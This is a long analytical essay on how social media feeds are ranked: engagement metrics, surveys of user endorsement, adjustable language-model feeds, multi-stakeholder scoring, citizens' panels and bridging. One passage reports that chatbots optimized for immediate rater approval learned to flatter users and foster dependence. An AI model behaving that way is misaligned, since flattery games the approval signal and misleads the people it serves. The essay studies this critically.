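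In a 14-day test on live users, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. The paper gives all these changes in percentage points, but a count of sessions can't be measured that way, so they are probably relative changes. The improvements are small but real, and the drop in complaints suggests that people disliked their feeds a little less. Two weeks is too short to show whether any gain in visits would last.

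The paper's subtitle promises to capture "long-term user value", but the way the question was selected undermines that aim. The question about worth came closest to asking people what they valued, and it performed worst because the test was whether they returned the next day. A video that teaches a man to fix a dripping tap may be well worth his time and give him no reason to come back. The winning question asks for a forecast rather than a judgment of value, and people can accurately forecast doing things they don't value, as when a smoker who wants to quit expects to buy another pack.

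The question about returning is still reasonable, since many people go back to things because they enjoy them. Answers to it probably overlap with answers about worth. The paper reports a correlation of 0.63 between the two, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. But the platform could not learn from the test about cases where the two differ, because the outcomes included no measure of connection or well-being and also left out the "worth your time" question that the team had already written.

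### The platforms' case

Companies have a reasonable argument for trusting return visits. Jonathan Stray, who helped organize the workshop research, told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. He also said that no platform had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015.

Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed when MSI began and now heads Instagram, went further in September 2026, when he told Australian journalists that engagement could fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction fell sharply too. Australia was planning a law that would let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations (Reynoso, 2026, *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill*). Mosseri was speaking at the launch of a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson,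 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

His most interesting argument, quoted in Schoon (2026), *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, is that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed, so that creators and then friends "get drowned out". The arithmetic supports this, since a shop that posts five times a day adds 150 posts for every one from a cousin who posts monthly. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. That may be partly true, but a chronological feed also rewards frequent posting. A simpler reply to his argument is that Instagram could offer a chronological feed containing only friends.

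The claim about engagement comes with a figure, a fall of up to 50%. That is well above the 10% drop in time spent that academics found in an experiment on Instagram, though engagement and time spent are different measures. For satisfaction, Constantin relays only that the scores "fall off a cliff". Such a fall would be remarkable because ranking changes rarely move these scores, but removing the algorithm is a far bigger change than most. Meta could clear this up by publishing the survey question and the results.

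Even if both claims are accurate, they describe the average user, and the Australian proposal would let people choose. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed in 2022. Mosseri was also comparing ranking with no ranking, while the dispute over metrics is about what ranking should optimize for. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested one alternative, ranking by what users say they want to see, and found that it reduced divisive content relative to engagement ranking.

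Mosseri listed less time on the platform among the drawbacks of a chronological feed. In 2018, Zuckerberg had presented less time on Facebook as a tradeoff for improving it. Anika Wells, Australia's communications minister, gave the obvious commercial explanation in a speech: "the longer we stay, the more valuable we are" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

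### Returning to an app one would pay to remove

Stray's argument depends on people coming back because a service is good for them. They might also come back because everybody else is there. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) use an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students to separate these reasons.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their classmates carried on as usual. An offer was then drawn at random, and students whose answers showed they would accept it could be paid to deactivate, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The researchers then asked the same question for the case where the other participants at the student's university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, students said how much they would pay, or need to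 be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, leave the app.

| Average value that users put on four weeks of the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Access while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Access while some others leave | $39 | $37 |
| Having the app on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

TikTok users wanted $55 each to leave the app on their own but would each pay $24 for everyone to leave. The researchers call this a *product market trap*, in which people feel pressure to use something they would rather did not exist. Among users who wanted the app gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Nonusers would also pay for everyone to leave, which suggests that the apps make people who don't use them worse off.

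The result is less clear-cut for individuals than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram users, the figures were 46% and 57%. The share of users caught in the trap therefore depends on how the researchers asked. Students are also more exposed than most people to what their peers are doing. Still, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) finds a gain when it values the apps the standard way, which takes other people's use as given, and a loss when it counts the effects on nonusers.

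An ordinary test of a ranking change has the same limitation. The platform changes the feed for some users while their friends carry on as before, so it measures something like the $55 and never the −$24. A feature that made users more worried about being away would raise return visits and pass the test. However, the experiment behind these figures compared having an app with not having it, so it cannot show whether a different ranking would have freed anyone from the trap.

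### Services that do not depend on advertising

If revenue ruins metrics of connection, they should last longer on services that don't sell advertisements. On the poor-proxy view, such a service could keep a careful metric even when it reduced visits, and a held-out measure of connection would rise with the metric. On the in-principle view, the metric would still fail, because optimizing it would replace people's own reasons for getting in touch. On the third explanation, every incomplete proxy fails when optimized hard enough, so a service under less pressure to grow could do well by stopping the optimization early.

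A service without advertising can still depend on return visits. A dating app that charges by the month earns less from two people who meet in their first week than from two who keep looking. A public broadcaster that loses its audience will find it harder to defend its funding. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe could also catch paying subscribers, since their friends would still be using the service. A fair comparison therefore needs a service that can lose visits without risking its income, which is a stricter condition than having no advertising.

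FaceTime and text messaging both score near the top of the Neely index. Apple earns money from FaceTime mainly by selling devices, and phone companies sell texting as part of a plan. The high scores are consistent with the idea that connection does better where nobody profits from attention. But they are equally consistent with the view that metrics of connection fail in principle, because neither service optimizes such a metric.

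A closer case is Sparkable, a nonprofit social media platform that the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes. It uses a form of *bridging*, giving more visibility to posts that get high ratings from users who have disagreed on other subjects. Its stated aim is to foster empathy and joy. So an organization without shareholders chose an unusual metric, but the commercial video platform Dailymotion also introduced a recommender meant to expose people to different opinions, so the choice doesn't seem to require nonprofit status. Approval across a disagreement is also not the same as connection, and adopting a metric isn't evidence that it works. To test the rival predictions, Sparkable would have to optimize its metric for a long time and check it against something like the Neely question.

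Small services have difficulty measuring effects on connection. A service that can survey only 1,000 users in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question about connection, and ranking changes seldom have an effect that large. Most companies with enough users to detect smaller effects depend on advertising, and their launch rules tend to lead them to drop a metric that reduces visits before anyone can learn whether it would have improved connection. Past failures are therefore a biased sample, drawn mainly from metrics that a company had reason to believe would keep people coming back. They are weak evidence about metrics that no company would have kept.

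## Ranking by what people endorse

When Meta's researchers compared survey questions, they kept the one that best predicted return visits rather than the one about whether a video had been worth people's time. Other researchers want platforms to rank posts by *endorsement* instead, meaning a person's considered approval of what they saw or how they spent their time, whether or not it brings them back.

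### How approval enters the formula

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, argue that people judge better when they are informed, have had time to deliberate and, perhaps, are looking back. They use the word "endorse" only in passing, about people who watch more television than they approve of afterwards, but the example illustrates the idea. If someone watches forty minutes of car crash videos at midnight, a platform can take that as evidence of interest. If it shows them the total the next morning and asks whether they are glad they spent the time that way, they may say no.

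Companies have usually used judgments like this to change a feed in three steps. First, they name what they want more or less of, such as clickbait. Next, they collect labels for some examples from paid raters or user surveys, and train a model to label the rest. Then they adjust the system, for instance by launching only the changes that improve the result or by moving individual posts up and down. Ranking by clicks had rewarded the misleading headlines of clickbait. Companies then tried measuring how long readers stayed on a page, but Stray and colleagues report that models trained on people's judgments worked better than such hand-built measures.

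The simplest version for endorsement adds one term to the ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × P(approval)

P(approval) is the predicted chance that this user would approve of the post, and w is the weight the platform gives to approval. Under X's 2023 weights, the invented jibe about a local election had an engagement score of 0.745, and the news of the lost dog had 0.670. If the user has a 20% chance of approving of the jibe and a 70% chance of approving of the lost-dog post, the lost-dog post ranks first at any w above 0.15. The company still has to choose w, because it can learn from people's answers what they approve of, but not how much their approval should count relative to a reply.

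### When more use means less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why people sometimes do things they don't approve of, using the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

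Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at posts one at a time. Each post is worth *v* to the reflective self for as long as that self stays interested, and takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self is still interested with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the post also appeals to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next post before the reflective self can decide to stop. The reflective self foresees all this and opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile. On average, then,

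posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user sees while the reflective self is interested. The second covers the posts after that, which have no value to the user and take up time. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Value of the visit |
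|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, visits get 40% longer and lose four-fifths of their value. A platform that tracks only visit length sees steady improvement until *p* passes 5/6, when the user suddenly quits. It could have reached the same 14 posts per visit by showing posts that stayed interesting for longer (a *q* of about 0.93), and those visits would be worth 7.

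Tempting posts can benefit the user in this model. If they are also somewhat better posts, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the value of a visit rises to 6 at p = 0.5 and then falls.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, and it still fails because it looks only at behavior. Revenue plays no part in the failure, and neither do by-product states. Even a small amount of other data about the platform's content could help it.

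The model assumes that the reflective self is right. A tired nurse who spends an evening on silly videos may disown it the next day because it sounds like a waste, even if it was the rest she needed. Endorsement can be wrong in such cases and still improve a feed, as long as it adds information that the length of her visit leaves out.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking differed from what its users said they wanted (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for them and hid the page so they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random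 order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
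| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers want tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. It was a poor guide on politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that people wanted less.

The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's own selection, and left readers happier.

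Nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. Readers had endorsed a feed that was calmer but also showed them much less from their opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers, not the readers, chose to favor such tweets, but this choice affected only the order of tweets that the reader had rated equally.

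A real platform would probably get weaker results, because the simulation used people's actual answers, while a platform has to predict them. One platform's predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If both follow bell curves, ranking by such predictions would raise approval only about a fifth as much as ranking by the answers. But a platform has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome. The answers also fall short of endorsement as Stray and colleagues describe it, because people gave them moments after reading, in a survey long enough to tire them.

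Some kinds of engagement come closer to endorsement than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the study of 715 X users. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm was more likely to promote. The posts that users liked and reposted matched their values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans).

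These figures suggest that a platform could rank posts closer to what people endorse, without a survey, by giving more weight to likes and reposts and less to replies. But the engagement data came from only 149 people, and nobody in the study saw a feed ranked with different weights. When Li and Gao applied X's lower reply weight to election posts, the order hardly changed.

### Putting the request into words

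A platform can also let users say in advance what they want. Language models have made this practical because they can compare a written request with a post even when the two share no words.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the ranking formula in the same way as a survey prediction:

score = ordinary score + w × (predicted fit between the item and the request)

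The team collected 220,000 of a large language model's judgments of how well a given film fitted a given request, then trained a faster system to imitate them. Having the large model judge every item for each request would be far too slow. The faster system can search the whole catalog for matches and can also reorder a list that another program has chosen.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes looking for films with this system plus the usual filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. On seven-point scales, they rated their control at 5.4 with written requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results are encouraging for choosing films, but eight minutes is too short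 to learn whether people later approved of what they watched.

In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with social media. Fifteen users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds for it, described what they wanted in ordinary language. The software turned each description into a list of sources and rules for what to include. Users could edit these and set how much relevance, recency and popularity counted. Over several weeks they built 36 feeds, 15 of them with instructions to filter something out. Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content after a few edits, and six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built another.

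Alexandria, a browser extension for X, lets users choose from a list of values instead of typing their own into a text box. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gathered 145 values from six published lists and reduced them to 78 that a language model can look for in a post. The model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 2, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The extension then sorts posts by the weighted sum of their ratings. In one study, 10 of 12 people preferred having all 78 values to a shorter list. In another, with 257 people, the 44 who had all 78 gave average weights of 0.47 to "Cheerful", 0.28 to "True friendship" and −0.33 to "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

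All these studies were small or brief, and the participants knew that they were trying out a new tool. A larger test is under way outside the laboratory. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky, an adjustable feed on Bluesky, by the end of August 2026. Jonathan Stray developed MySky with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). Its designers also built in a preference for posts that seem constructive. The number of users is good evidence that people want such a feed, but not of how it affects them.

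### Whether approving of a post tracks connection

Kolluri and colleagues kept only values that someone could recognize in a single post. They dropped "Diversity of Content", for example, because it belongs to a whole feed. Meaning and connection have the same problem on a larger scale, since they belong to relationships and projects that last for years.

Suppose a woman gives "True friendship" a weight of 0.8. A stranger's long tribute to her own best friend could get the top rating of 2 and score 1.6. A message from the woman's best friend saying that the boiler is working again would probably score 0. The rating measures whether a post is about friendship, and the model has no information about who the woman's friends are.

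A survey avoids this mistake, because the woman knows whose boiler it is and can say that she was glad to hear about it. But her approval covers only what she wants to see. One Bonsai user was pleased to get researchers' posts about their research without their posts about politics. That is sensible with colleagues, but a man who did the same to his brother would approve of every post he saw and gradually know his brother less well. The man's score would not include the view of his brother, who would be left wondering why nobody ever answers the rest of his posts.

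One remedy is to ask people whom they want to hear from instead of which posts they like. Facebook's users had found posts from close contacts more meaningful, and in the X study the accounts people followed matched their values much better than the algorithm's feed did. One Bonsai participant returned to an ordinary feed of followed accounts after noticing that the posts they engaged with most came from those accounts. But following is an imperfect sign of endorsement, since another participant followed some academics mainly to avoid looking like a bad member of the community. A private list of people would reduce that pressure.

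Ranking by endorsement may also help people connect even when nobody asks about connection. One Letterboxd user wanted films that he and his partner could enjoy together, and another wanted something for regular movie nights with friends who like science fiction. The ranker only has to find a film that the friends will approve of, and any closeness comes from spending the evening together. Someone who thinks connection arises only as a by-product could accept this, since the friends want a good film and the ranker is built to find one. But the ranker would get the same score if everyone watched the film alone.

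### Asking again a month later

Asking users about longer periods could reveal some of what questions about posts miss. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of their recommendations and use over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how happy they are with it or how well it fits their goals. The man who had filtered his brother might notice that they hadn't spoken since the spring. Technology companies have used versions of this idea, called "the regret test", but Stray and colleagues give no results from them.

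Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar proposal for AI chatbots. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that is trained and judged on delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They say companies seldom do this because delayed answers are sparse and noisy, and it is hard to tell which of many earlier events led to them. Someone who sees 200 posts a day in a feed sees 6,000 in a month, and a single answer of "four out of ten" can't show a ranker which of those posts to move down.

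A delayed question, like a survey about connection, can still help a company choose between two rankers if it has thousands of answers from users of each. It is therefore more useful as a test before a launch, or as a held-out measure, than as a term in the ranking formula.

### Whether a feed can shape approval

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, distinguishes people's behavior, preferences and values, and warns that the feed may change their values over time. If so, a platform could raise users' approval by changing their standards, without changing the posts it shows.

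There is good evidence that the way options are displayed influences what people choose. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose from a list of songs by unknown artists, sorted by earlier downloads. The same song could become a hit in one group and fail in another, because early downloads moved it up the list, which led to more downloads. A song's quality, as judged by a group that didn't see the rankings, was a poor guide to its success. An order that affects what people choose may well affect what they say they like, although downloading a song isn't the same as endorsing it on reflection.

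Chatbots provide a harsher test, because companies have directly optimized them for approval. In a common training method, raters choose the better of two answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. This works well for code, which a rater can check on the spot. Anderson and colleagues argue that in conversations about relationships and hard decisions, the method has taught models to flatter. They cite studies in which models endorsed people's questionable accounts of events far more readily than other people did, and in which flattering models left users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the good of others. In another study, people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it.

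This is a failure under optimization, and it concerns a measure that sounds much better than clicks. Defenders of the in-principle view can fairly say they would have predicted it. But the raters judged answers immediately, without knowing how the advice would turn out, so they met neither of the conditions that matter most to Stray's group. Feeds also differ from chatbots because a ranker can only promote flattering posts, not write them, although creators will supply more if it does, just as BuzzFeed and the Polish party supplied posts that drew comments. The result is strong evidence against ranking by quick questions about single posts, which is how platforms now use surveys. It is weaker evidence against ranking by slower questions, because nobody seems to have optimized for those hard enough to learn whether they fail too.

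Proponents can also reply that influence alone doesn't make approval worthless. People learn to like opera from friends who take them to it, and few people would call their enjoyment fake. Approval would be worrying if it depended on staying inside the feed. A platform could look for this by asking people who have spent some months on a different feed to rate the same posts. Lerman still wants more surveys of reflective preferences, alongside direct measures of well-being.

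### Whether asking spoils the experience

Asking people about an experience can spoil it, as it did for people who had to track their happiness during *The Rite of Spring*, but surveying a few users afterwards avoids most of that risk. Written requests are harder to defend, because every user has to put their wishes into words before getting any benefit.

Some of the Bonsai users found this difficult, and others found it unpleasant. One wanted a feed that matched their sense of humor but found it hard to describe. Another wanted to see less about a war or other political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. A third knew that ordinary feeds also create echo chambers, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Clicking past a post may produce the same feed as writing an instruction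 never to see another like it, but people feel responsible for the instruction.

Requests can also be too precise. A Letterboxd user began with a detailed description of a film, then decided that "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". This is a small example of what Elster had in mind, since nobody can specify a surprise in advance. She got around the problem within eight minutes by deliberately leaving details out of her request. Bonsai participants suggested another solution, which was to give examples of posts they liked and let the software work out what the posts had in common.

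Engagement ranking also makes people self-conscious. The Bonsai user who wanted a feed to match their sense of humor said that on ordinary feeds they had to think before liking or replying, in case it affected what they would see later. To them, a like was a way to communicate with someone, and Bonsai let them use it that way again because the feed followed their written instructions. Asking people a question once, away from the conversation, may therefore interfere less with friendship than software that treats every friendly gesture as a request for similar posts.

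## Deliberation and multi-stakeholder metrics

A platform that ranks by endorsement asks users about their own feeds but doesn't ask anyone how those feeds affect other people, such as a man whose brother has filtered out his posts. A second group of proposals therefore lets people affected by a ranking, including some who never use the platform, help decide what it should measure.

### Choosing a metric with the people it affects

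Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, gives two reasons not to leave the matter to individual settings. First, most users never change them, so the platform's defaults decide what most people see. Second, choices that are sensible for each person can still leave their community worse off. For example, if everyone in a town hides posts about the council because they find them boring, nobody hears that the library is closing.

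Facebook and YouTube both said they were optimizing for something like well-being, Facebook with MSI and YouTube with surveys of user satisfaction. Stray found no public record that either had consulted the people who were supposed to benefit. (Facebook had surveyed users, but they had no say in the formula.) He also objected that both companies measured individuals, because a good average can hide harm to one city or age group. Even a measure of the whole community can mislead, because polarization may appear to fall when a minority has only gone quiet. Average loneliness on a forum will likewise fall when its loneliest members leave.

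Stray recommends that a company first decide which community it means to serve and involve that community's members in choosing a measure, either new or existing. The company then judges the team running the feed by that measure, and either writes it into the ranking formula or uses it to compare designs. Afterward, it checks how people have been affected and changes the measure if necessary. At each stage, it publishes enough for outsiders to take part. Stray expects the measure to keep changing, partly because people learn to game it and the world changes. For example, a count of invitations to meet in person would have meant something very different during the lockdowns of April 2020.

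His example of people designing a metric together comes from a charity that delivers donated food. Researchers helped the charity's staff, donors, drivers and recipients build numerical models of how they would trade off factors such as travel time and neighborhood poverty. When a donation comes in, each model ranks the possible matches, and a ranked-choice vote among the models picks one. The charity's task is much simpler than a platform's because everyone involved wants the food to reach people who need it, while the parties to a social network often want different things.

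The wider review by Stray and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, lists 32 values that a feed might serve. The team started from four earlier lists and added suggestions from a workshop of about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society. Nearly all the participants worked in the United States, so the team also drew on other traditions, such as African philosophies that emphasize the bonds between people. Connection and community each have an entry, with suggested survey statements such as "I have friends with whom I can share my joys and sorrows". Meaning has no separate entry but is included under personal growth. The suggested statements mostly concern a person's life as a whole, so they are better suited to checking a ranking than to ordering posts.

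Stray and colleagues also report that once a team has changed a ranking to promote a value, it may set a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes can reduce the measure of that value. With a guardrail on connection, teams would reject changes that reduced it too much, as they often do now with changes that reduce return visits. But the review lists how to decide which values come first as an open problem, because the people affected by these systems have no agreed process for setting priorities or settling conflicts.

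### When the parties want different things

A multi-stakeholder metric scores a ranking by its effects on several parties and combines the scores. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three feeds. "Outsiders" are people who don't use the app but are affected by it, such as a café owner whose business is the subject of a false rumor.

| Feed | Users | Creators | Platform | Outsiders | Sum | Sum with users counted four times | Lowest score |
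|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends first | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 45 | 2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 42 | 6 |
| Viral | 5 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 26 | 41 | 2 |

If the parties' scores are simply added together, the viral feed ranks first. If users' scores are counted four times, perhaps because there are so many users, the feed that puts friends first ranks highest. Under a rule that protects whoever does worst, the balanced feed does. The parties' scores are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on which rule is used.

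The scores may not be comparable either, since an 8 for users might stand for closeness and a 9 for creators might stand for income. A ranked vote avoids this problem because the parties only rank the feeds. Here, if each party gives two points to its favorite and one to its second choice, the feeds tie at four points each. Adding advertisers as a fifth party would probably break the tie in favor of the viral feed, so whoever chooses the voters may also decide the result.

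Stray and colleagues accept that no way of combining preferences is neutral. One modest requirement is that a platform should never choose a feed if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, but this rules out none of the three feeds above. They also describe a method that allows small losses for well-served users in return for large gains for others. This could suit connection, because one more friendly reply probably means more to someone who gets one a month than to someone who gets fifty a day. At the time of the review, no platform had used these methods in practice. The methods also depend on honest information, but creators have a reason to exaggerate how many people want their posts.

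### Citizens' panels

Deliberation might settle some of these conflicts better than calculation. *Towards Platform Democracy* (Aviv Ovadya, Belfer Center, 2021) objects that corporate chief executives make decisions about the speech of billions of people, under pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments. It proposes "platform democracy", in which the most divisive issues go to a democratic process whose verdict would give the platform a "people's mandate". Equality by Lot (2022), a website about sortition (choosing decision-makers by lottery), describes the paper as a case for using sortition to govern social networks. In a later talk of the same title, Ovadya (2022) justified the proposal partly by arguing that people should decide for themselves whether they want feeds ranked to help bridge divides.

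Suppose Facebook had called such a panel in December 2017, before launching MSI. A lottery picks 150 people, and the organizers check that the group resembles the population in age, sex and country. Over four days, engineers explain the proposed points, publishers and psychologists criticize them, and the members discuss examples in small groups. Even members who know no mathematics can object that the formula ignores what people say to each other. The panel votes on changes, and a year later it meets again to compare how connected people feel with and without the new ranking.

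If every metric leaves something out, the second meeting is the more important one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed changing the metric repeatedly as the goods it omits suffer, and users are well placed to notice losses such as a cousin who has stopped posting. A yearly meeting could still be useful for software that a company can retune at any time, because companies don't always retune it quickly. Facebook took over a year to stop rewarding angry reactions after staff proposed cutting their weight.

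Cost is a fair objection for a small service. Paying 150 people $200 a day for four days comes to $120,000, and a large platform could afford that even if travel, interpreters and staff raised it tenfold. The size of the panel is a bigger problem. With a simple lottery, a group that makes up 1% of users has a 22% chance of getting no places on the panel. Organizers can reserve places for small groups, but they must then decide which groups deserve them.

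Organizers can also steer a panel without meaning to, because they choose the experts and write the questions. A panel asked how many points a comment should earn may never consider whether comments should earn points at all. Hearing witnesses from opposing sides and letting members change the agenda both help. An outside body could run the meetings so that the company doesn't control them, although someone still has to appoint that body.

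Meta has held panels of this kind, which it calls Community Forums. In 2022, it ran one with Stanford University in which about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. That is enough people to include members of many small groups. But Meta chose the subject, which was how to deal with bad behavior rather than what a feed should optimize, and it was free to reject the advice.

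This matters a lot on the poor-proxy view. If companies keep or drop metrics based on revenue, a panel that only advises can improve the formula but can't stop a company from dropping it once visits fall. A company could promise in advance to use the panel's metric for two years, or to publish its reasons for each recommendation it rejects. A stronger arrangement would make the panel part of the company's governance and give it authority to supervise the board's decisions about algorithms. Few boards would volunteer for this, so a law would probably have to require it.

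### Requiring approval from both sides

A panel that wanted a feed to help people get along might choose bridging, the approach that Sparkable takes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, note that Community Notes, the feature through which X users add context to posts, works on the same principle. In the simplest version for a feed, a post's score is the lower of two groups' approval ratings:

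score = min(approval in group 1, approval in group 2)

In this invented example, a town is arguing about closing a street to cars. Drivers make up 80% of the platform's users there and cyclists 20%.

| Post | Drivers who approve | Cyclists who approve | All users who approve | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on the cyclists' campaign | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10 |
| A photo of the sunset | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70 |
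| News that the playground has reopened | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55 |
| A driver and a cyclist on why they disagree | 55% | 50% | 54% | 50 |

The attack ranks first by total approval and last by bridging. Its bridging score would stay at 10 even if it became more popular with drivers, so to reach more people, its author has to write something that cyclists can accept.

Some authors will then be polite only for the sake of the audience, and defenders of the in-principle view worry about this kind of change in motive. The motive matters less here than between friends. Stocker's patient lost something on learning that Smith had visited out of duty, but a cyclist who gets a civil answer from a stranger has most of what they wanted, whatever the stranger's reasons.

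However, the sunset ranks first, and the more useful conversation between the driver and the cyclist ranks second to last. Klingefjord and colleagues, who promote a rival method, complain that broad agreement often selects vague statements. When members of the public voted on principles for an AI system, one result was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". They also argue that bridging favors what most people already accept over what a few have learned from experience.

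The result also depends on how the platform divides people. If it had compared older users with younger ones, and each group had the same mix of drivers and cyclists, the attack would have scored 74, higher than the sunset. Someone therefore has to decide which disagreement matters most.

Bridging is also a poor measure of most friendships. A woman's message that her biopsy was clear matters enormously to six people, but neither drivers nor cyclists as a group have any reason to rate it. At best, the rule improves how strangers interact.

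### Asking what people attend to

Klingefjord and colleagues try to avoid both vague agreement and political slogans by asking people what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice. In one of their examples, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend looks for one that is open and allows the intimacy they want. Both are criteria, but only the second concerns something the person cherishes. The team defines a value as a set of criteria of this second kind that people often use together.

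In the trial, a chatbot interviewed people about how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone gave a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it or asked about a time when they had lived by it. It then summarized the answers on a "values card", which the person could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

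In the next stage, a language model writes a short story about someone who moves from the value on one card to the value on another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else important, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. Where most participants agree, the team draws an arrow from the old value to the new, and these arrows form a *moral graph*.

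The team finds the leading values with PageRank, a formula designed to rank web pages by the links between them. If people judge patience wiser than firmness, and curiosity wiser than patience, curiosity also gets some credit for the first judgment. The team compares this to filling a job by asking everyone for a referral and following the referrals, instead of holding a direct vote.

The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics, who typically spent 15 minutes on it. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly. Among people who had experience of abortion or had considered one, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more judgments came in, PageRank moved this value up the ranking, while a count of direct votes moved it down slightly. The team hopes the method can find expertise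 without anyone naming the experts, but this evidence covers only one value on one question.

A bigger weakness is that the team designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Some of the agreement may therefore show only that the language model writes persuasive stories, a risk the team acknowledges. Showing other participants the same pairs of values in reverse order would help measure how much the stories influenced agreement.

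The trial was about chatbots, and it stopped before anyone trained a model on the graph. For a feed, an interviewer could ask people about times when contact with someone mattered. One person might recall looking for a chance to help a friend before the friend had to ask. A platform could then look for posts that offer such chances. Stray and colleagues similarly suggest finding posts by people who need support, for example after a bereavement, but they warn that the topic alone is not enough, since a post about football may be an invitation to watch a match together or only a list of scores.

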